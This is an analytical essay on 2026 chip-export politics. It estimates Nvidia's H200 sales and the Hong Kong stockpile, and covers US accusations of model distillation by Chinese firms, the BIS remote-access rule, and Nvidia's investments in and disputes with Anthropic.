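In August Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave that figure on 17 November and added that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

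Kress did not give the number of chips either, but it can be estimated from the price per chip. Fintool's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 Imports Days After US Approval* (2026), an automated article for investors, valued two million H200s at roughly $54 billion, or $27,000 each. The article is weak evidence, but its price is plausible given Anthropic's figure of about $23,500 for the older H100. At that price, the $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. The July quarter could add at most 33,000, for a total of around 120,000.

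Even in the October quarter, the Chinese sales made up only 2.2 percent of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. A full year at that rate would bring in $9.6 billion, about a fifth of the $50 billion Huang thought China could be worth. Nvidia also told shareholders it had been unable to pass any of the 25 percent tariff on to its customers. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have cost Nvidia $600 million on that quarter's Chinese sales.

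### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

Far more H200s may have been bound for mainland China than Nvidia's sales suggest. About 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people quoted in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by then, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

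The estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth $16.2 billion, but Nvidia had reported at most $3.3 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the two quarters to October. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the chips, intermediaries may have bought some outside the licensing programme, or the estimate may be too high. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters.

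If the estimate is right, the stockpile contains a great deal of computing power. Dividing the H200's total processing performance (TPP) by the H20's gives its size in H20s:

600,000 × 15,832 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 4.0 million H20s

The chips in Hong Kong would therefore have as much processing power as four years of H20 sales to China at the 2024 rate, which Anthropic put at about a million a year. Their memory bandwidth would match that of only 720,000 H20s, or less than nine months of sales.

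The stockpile would also be large compared with China's own production. Using spending as a rough measure of computing power, the $16.2 billion is 3.8 percent of what Nvidia's data-centre business would sell in a year at the October quarter's rate. IFP's price comparison implies that a dollar spent on H200s buys about two-thirds as much computing power as a dollar spent on Blackwell chips, which lowers the share to about 2.5 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate Huawei's capacity at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2.2 percent by 2027, so the stockpile would equal between six months and a little over a year of Huawei's output.

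By the same method, the chips Nvidia did sell in the October quarter would equal between a quarter and two-thirds of what Huawei made in those three months. Adding China's other chipmakers would reduce both fractions.

These estimates suggest that Beijing gave up a lot of computing power to protect its chip industry. They also support Amodei's view that unrestricted sales would have helped China considerably. His fear has not really been tested, because most of the chips did not reach China.

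Nobody is using the chips while they sit in Hong Kong. Kress told analysts that Nvidia's processors were in full use at every cloud company it served and that some customers were renewing long rental contracts for Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, according to the translated call in Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Nvidia was selling so little to China that the shortage supporters of the GAIN AI Act feared was not much of a problem, but 600,000 idle H200s would be a real loss to companies elsewhere that were short of compute.

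### What limits Chinese developers

What Chinese companies paid and ordered in 2026 is better evidence of a chip shortage than the executives' complaints on which Amodei had relied.

One of Reuters' sources said that at the end of October a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000), about three times its price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 for each chip and its share of the server. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. The higher rental prices show that part of the increase was worldwide, but Chinese buyers were paying several times what Nvidia's own customers had agreed to pay.

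The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow in China. The combined list price was over $35 billion, or about $12,000 a card. The companies probably would not have ordered so many if compute were as abundant in China as Huang told Patel.

The order also supports part of Huang's case. More than $35 billion is a lot of business, and Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's products when they could get them.

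Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is the best evidence that a Chinese developer can build a very strong model despite a shortage of chips. It weakens Amodei's claim at Davos that Chinese models had never really caught up. It does not show that the January rule helped China, because Moonshot can hardly have relied on the new H200 sales, which Kessler was still describing as trivial in July.

American officials offered two explanations for Kimi. They said Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips, and Axios reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the company had developed the model by distilling Anthropic's technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade restrictions against Chinese companies that carried out "industrial-scale distillation attacks."

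A developer that collects a stronger model's answers avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like, which often takes trial and error on a very large number of problems. The developer still needs chips to train its own model and serve it to users.

In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States.

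Part of the dispute is over how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The second view is more plausible. Many companies can collect answers from Claude or ChatGPT, but few have built a model as good as Moonshot's K3, so the company's own engineering must have contributed.

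If the US official is right, chip controls alone will not keep China far behind, because each new American model gives Chinese developers better material to copy through distillation. But stopping distillation would make chips more important to them, because they would have to do more of the expensive training themselves.

Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing them. These chips do not appear in the H200 sales figures, because Nvidia's customer is the data centre's owner or supplier. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these rented chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

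This suggests that Moonshot currently releases a major model about every six months. If the releases are evenly spaced, its newest model is on average three months old. Doubling the interval to twelve months would raise that average to six. The loss of overseas chips would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's lag, and more if its new models were also weaker.

A delay of that size is much shorter than the five years or so needed for the slower pace of development Amodei hopes for. It also counts against Huang's claim that China can manage with its own chips, at least for now. Moonshot may have exaggerated the damage, since it has a reason to want both governments to ease their restrictions.

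### What Washington did

Brian Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January, would let Congress block chip licences. Until July, a congressional veto would have stopped very few chips because Beijing was already keeping them out. Once Beijing relaxed its block, a veto could have stopped much of the $2.4 billion of sales in the October quarter. Mast's supporters could fairly argue that the United States should not depend on the Chinese government to limit China's supply of chips.

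John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, made his allegation about Nvidia's help to DeepSeek in a January letter to the commerce secretary, Nellis reported. Nvidia denied it, but the letter raised the issue of technical support, which limits on chip quality do not settle. Huang said Nvidia's engineers often double speed, which would be worth as much as twice the hardware to a company that cannot buy more chips. But such support is a normal part of selling GPUs, and an engineer who makes a model run faster may not know who will use it later.

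By the summer the administration was treating some Chinese companies as both approved customers and offenders. Washington had licensed Alibaba to buy H200s, and in September US agencies named it among the six companies they accused of distillation. These policies can be consistent, since a government may want a company to buy American chips but not to copy American models. Still, more H200s would let Alibaba train larger models on any distilled material, which would make that material more useful.

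From 19 November, BIS requires exporters to have a licence for advanced AI chips used in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Amodei and Pottinger had asked in January 2025 for limits on data centres abroad that might help China's AI efforts.

The November rule may affect leading Chinese developers more than the January rule did. Beijing has shown that it can refuse H200 imports, but it has less control over what American suppliers send to data centres in other countries. If the rule works, Chinese companies will lose access to some of the best chips they use, including some more advanced than the H200. Enforcement will be difficult, because a Chinese customer can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, and a data centre's customers can change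 every month.

The rule also gives Beijing a reason to reconsider its import block. If Chinese developers cannot rent enough capacity abroad, the H200s in Hong Kong become more valuable to them, and officials will face more pressure to let the chips in. Beijing could instead cite the rule as further proof that China should depend on Huawei. Huang had warned of that outcome, though in 2026 both governments were pushing Chinese companies towards it.

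That same week, Nvidia's board set up a committee of independent directors, outside advisers and lawyers to oversee national security and export controls. According to Eastmoney, its tasks include strengthening Nvidia's communication with the US government. Huang had resigned five days earlier, on 12 November, over personal conduct that the board said did not meet the company's standards.

*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) reports that, as of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before going further. Nvidia had to make its case without Huang this time. A year earlier, he had made his case to Trump and Republican lawmakers in person, and Congress then left the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defence bill.

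## Relations between the companies after Davos

Amodei's criticism does not appear to have reduced Nvidia's investment in Anthropic. Nvidia went ahead with the investment it had agreed to in November 2025, and a year later it agreed to buy $10 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. The two companies clashed again in 2026, mostly over open-weight models and Amodei's warnings about AI in general rather than China.

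### How much of the first $10 billion arrived

Five weeks after Davos, NVIDIA listed "an investment and deep technology partnership with Anthropic" among its recent achievements in its quarterly results. NVIDIA probably would have left the deal out if it regretted it.

Anthropic had raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion. The round included part of the $15 billion that Nvidia and Microsoft had together promised, but Anthropic did not announce how much came from Nvidia.

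The price of Anthropic's $30 billion funding round suggests that Amodei's remarks did not alarm other investors. They valued the company at $350 billion before the new money, the same as in Nvidia's agreement three months earlier. If they had thought he was endangering its chip supply, they could have asked for a discount. This is only modest evidence, because a round of that size takes weeks to negotiate and they may have settled the price before he spoke.

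Nvidia's accounts do not show when it paid for its investment in Anthropic. In its report for the quarter to 26 April, Nvidia recorded net additions of $17.9 billion to its stakes in private companies and commitments to invest another $27 billion. The additions could have included the whole $10 billion for Anthropic, but Nvidia had also finalised a $30 billion investment in OpenAI, and its note on these stakes does not break them down by company.

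At a Morgan Stanley conference in March, Huang said Nvidia's $10 billion investment in Anthropic would probably be its last in the company, Juby Babu of Reuters reported. He said much the same about OpenAI, because both companies were preparing to go public, which would end Nvidia's chance to invest in them privately. This suggests that the decision wasn't a punishment for Amodei's criticism at Davos weeks earlier.

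OpenAI had no comparable public quarrel with Nvidia over exports, yet Nvidia replaced the $100 billion deal the two companies had announced in September 2025 with a $30 billion investment. The original deal was only a letter of intent, and OpenAI still got three times as much as Anthropic. Even so, if Huang had wanted to use Nvidia's money to punish critics of chip sales, he would hardly have cut OpenAI's deal and left Anthropic's alone.

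### The shares Nvidia agreed to buy in November

By September, Nvidia was considering another investment in Anthropic, of up to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic wanted Nvidia as an anchor investor, which commits to buying a set amount of shares before the company markets them widely. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $100 billion in the IPO at a valuation of around $2 trillion.

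Anthropic had to settle for less, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November, exactly a year after it announced the deal with Nvidia and Microsoft. In *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated from the final prospectus that this price valued the company at $1.10 trillion, or about $1.51 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. The shortfall had little to do with Davos. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) described investors as worried about heavy AI spending, debt costs, circular financing and regulation.

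Nvidia's purchase was part of a $26 billion sale of shares to seven technology companies, which was separate from the public offering and due to close immediately after it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) named the other buyers as Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an investment arm of TSMC. Nvidia's $10 billion was for 0.91 percent of Anthropic, in shares that generally carry no vote.

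Nvidia paid the same price as the public. Anthropic paid its banks a commission of $0.56 a share on the rest of the offering but none on Nvidia's shares, which saved it about $68 million. Nvidia did not sign the usual agreement to hold its shares for a fixed period after a listing, although US securities law restricts how soon it can resell them.

This purchase was probably a new investment, separate from the one Nvidia promised in November 2025. Cape Fear Advisors suggested that it might fulfil that promise, which would make Nvidia's total investment much smaller than it looks, but said that the link was its own inference. The prospectus ties the purchases by Google and AMD to earlier agreements, and Cape Fear Advisors found no such statement about Nvidia's. Anthropic had also counted part of the original promise towards its February round. And Nvidia had agreed to the first investment at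 a valuation of $350 billion, so it would have had little reason to wait and pay a far higher price. Even so, Nvidia may never have paid all of the first $10 billion.

If Nvidia paid both amounts in full, it owned about 3 percent of Anthropic after the listing, on the widest count of shares. The first investment alone would have bought roughly the same share a year earlier. Spending another $10 billion would have left Nvidia's stake about the same because Anthropic had issued many new shares and become much more expensive.

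Anthropic probably didn't need Nvidia's money. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Investors often ask for more than they expect to get in a popular offering, so real demand was lower, but probably still enough to replace Nvidia. Because an early commitment from a large supplier reassures other buyers, Nvidia's support may have helped Anthropic more than its cash did.

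The purchase was large but not exceptional for Nvidia. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* that the company spent that amount on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, said this left Nvidia "double exposed" to a fall in AI spending, as both supplier and shareholder. Buying more shares in Anthropic adds to that risk.

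Nvidia also had competitors to consider. In July AMD had agreed to supply Anthropic with hardware and buy up to $5 billion of its shares, a deal similar to Nvidia's in 2025. Every other major supplier of AI chips to Anthropic had either increased its stake or already held a large one, and Nvidia would have been the exception if it had stayed out in November. Huang had told Patel in April that he regretted letting Google and Amazon invest first, and the November investment was a chance to avoid repeating that mistake.

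### Whether Nvidia withheld anything else

Late chip deliveries or less engineering help would be harder for outsiders to detect than a withheld investment, but the published figures show no sign of either.

In its 2025 deal with Microsoft, Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure. By November 2026 it owed Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic had agreed to use Nvidia's chips through Azure, so the larger contract suggests that Nvidia was not trying to drive Anthropic away.

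Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Such growth requires much more computing power. Demand for Claude strained Anthropic's capacity, but Nvidia's other customers were also short of chips.

Over the same months Anthropic became less dependent on Nvidia. It started using AMD's chips, ordered more capacity from Google and Amazon, and formed a team to design its own chips. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic also told investors it can move work between types of hardware according to price and performance. Anthropic was already using three kinds of chip before Davos, and its revenue grew ninefold in ten months, so it had good reason to buy from every supplier that could deliver, even without the quarrel.

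### Hugging Face and open-weight models

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing and downloading open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to Claude but does not let customers download it, so the deal was an investment in one of the main alternatives to Anthropic's business.

Nvidia had its own reasons. In its annual report, it warned shareholders that open models could reduce demand for its products if developers ran them on competitors' hardware. Huang had the same fear about Chinese models running on Huawei's chips. If Nvidia owns the site where developers find their models, it can make versions tuned for its own GPUs easy to find.

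Nvidia's support for open models also predates the Davos interview. In July 2025, four months before Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, its spokesperson accused Anthropic of lobbying against open source. In its February results, Nvidia listed the Anthropic partnership and also promoted a cheaper substitute for Anthropic's models, its own Nemotron 3 family of open models. It claimed that companies serving open models on Blackwell chips had cut their costs by up to a factor of ten.

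Nvidia backed a €3 billion funding round for Mistral, a French developer known for open-weight models, three days before Reuters reported Nvidia's talks with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* that the amount Nvidia was considering for Anthropic was larger than Mistral's entire round.

Anthropic loses a customer when a business downloads a free model instead of paying for Claude. Nvidia can sell the hardware either way, and it may well sell more if thousands of companies run their own models, since few of them will use their chips as efficiently as Anthropic does. The two companies would therefore disagree about open models even if Nvidia stopped selling chips to China.

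### The White House lunch of 29 September

Huang and Amodei met on 29 September at a White House lunch for technology executives, where Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings on AI. Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. Stan (2026) summarised it in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* but could not confirm it.

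The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had drafted it, and Huang had helped win the AI developers' support for it. After the lunch, they all stood around Trump outside the building to show that the industry was united. So at the same event, Huang asked Amodei to sign a common position on safety and challenged his views on it.

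The reported argument was about Amodei's warnings, and chip sales to China do not appear in the account. By then Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were calling for heavier regulation and slower AI development. Huang had said that month that he wanted no new AI laws.

Nvidia had more to lose from a slowdown than from an export ban. Huang once estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, while by October Nvidia's data-centre business was selling about $430 billion a year. A slowdown that cut those sales by 12 percent would cost Nvidia as much as losing everything it hoped to sell in China. Its actual sales in China were only about 2 percent of the total, so by the autumn a ban would have done it little harm.

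Amodei was asking for a slowdown that could shrink Nvidia's whole market, so Huang had a reason to object whether or not he was angry about Davos. A slowdown might not reduce chip sales that much, however, because developers could train new models less often and still need more GPUs each year to serve their existing ones.

Huang challenged Amodei less than three weeks after the report that Nvidia might invest another $10 billion, and Nvidia agreed to do so by 10 November. Similarly, Anthropic had supported the GAIN AI Act a year earlier while negotiating its first deal with Nvidia. Both companies seem to treat policy arguments and contracts separately.

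### What Amodei went on saying about chips

Amodei did not soften his opposition to the sales. Later in January he published an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", in which he repeated the comparison with North Korea and the line about Boeing. He had stumbled over the wording in the interview, but repeating the comparison in writing after the headlines showed that it was deliberate.

In July Amodei said he opposed chip sales to China but not open models. This narrowed his disagreement with Nvidia, or at least clarified it, since Nvidia had accused Anthropic of campaigning against both. He has also argued that people can misuse open-weight models because nobody can monitor or control them after release. The two statements are compatible if he objects only to releasing the most dangerous models, but they explain why Nvidia and others still regard him as an opponent.

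In September, Amodei called for new measures to widen America's lead over China, and Anthropic left a technology trade group that opposed three bills to tighten export controls. Nvidia was considering its second investment in Anthropic that month. The timing suggests that Anthropic was unwilling to moderate its position for Nvidia's money, since it could have waited a few weeks.

Amodei's forceful remarks in January may have had some influence in Washington, where he lobbied for a ban the following month. They had no visible influence on Nvidia, which kept seeking permission to sell more chips to China. Its sales there stayed small during most of the year because of decisions in Beijing.

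### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's conflict with the US government was much more damaging to the company than its argument with Nvidia. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" and that it might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" for its positions (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). The prospectus did not name Trump, but Axios thought the meaning was clear and reported that Anthropic had no plans to change its behaviour, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

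Companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over one that was left out, so a warning there is not a forecast. Anthropic's list also covers Amodei's personal reputation and the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But the political risk was not just hypothetical, since the government had already blacklisted the company.

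That trouble probably did not stem from Amodei's remarks at Davos in January, when he called the administration's policy "crazy." Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon by early March, but the dispute was over limits on the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic would probably have taken the same position on those limits if Amodei had never mentioned chips. The passages quoted from the prospectus likewise refer to AI safety, not exports.

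There is no direct evidence that Amodei's remarks at Davos affected any later decision. It is plausible that they made officials less inclined to compromise with Anthropic, but David Sacks was already attacking the company months before the interview.

### Olson on Huang's return

Huang left Nvidia on 12 November and returned as chief executive on 23 November. The next day, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* (2026) that Trump had personally invited him back. She noted that Anthropic's shares fell on the news while other technology stocks rose.

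Olson thought the return could hurt Anthropic by strengthening open-weight models, which Huang had championed, and by giving Chinese developers access to better chips. She expected Huang to promote sales to China less openly than before, but thought Trump's lack of interest in the issue might embolden him in private.

One day's movement in a stock that had been trading for less than a week is weak support for this. Olson also offered another explanation, that investors were choosing between suppliers of AI infrastructure and sellers of AI models. Some investors told her that cheaper Chinese models would mainly affect the middle of the market. Anthropic could still do well if drug developers, banks and armed forces kept paying for the best models.

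She was more persuasive about access to Trump. Huang had cultivated the president's friendship, while Trump had called Anthropic's leaders "leftwing nut jobs". The government decides who may buy advanced chips, and it can restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models. A chief executive who can call the president is likely to have more influence over both decisions than one who publishes an essay.

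Olson suggested that Anthropic's founders might now have to soften their approach, because a listed company has a duty to its shareholders. This is less true of Anthropic than of most companies, because it is a public benefit corporation. It told investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders and the trust that elects most of the board also have enough votes to ignore investors in the offering who want a quieter chief executive, though the founders could still choose to be more diplomatic.

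Huang's advantage may also shrink. Democrats made large gains in the November midterm elections, and Amodei had already been working with members of both parties on chip controls. Trump's administration will control export licences until January 2029, but a Congress with more Democrats could be more willing to limit which sales it can approve.
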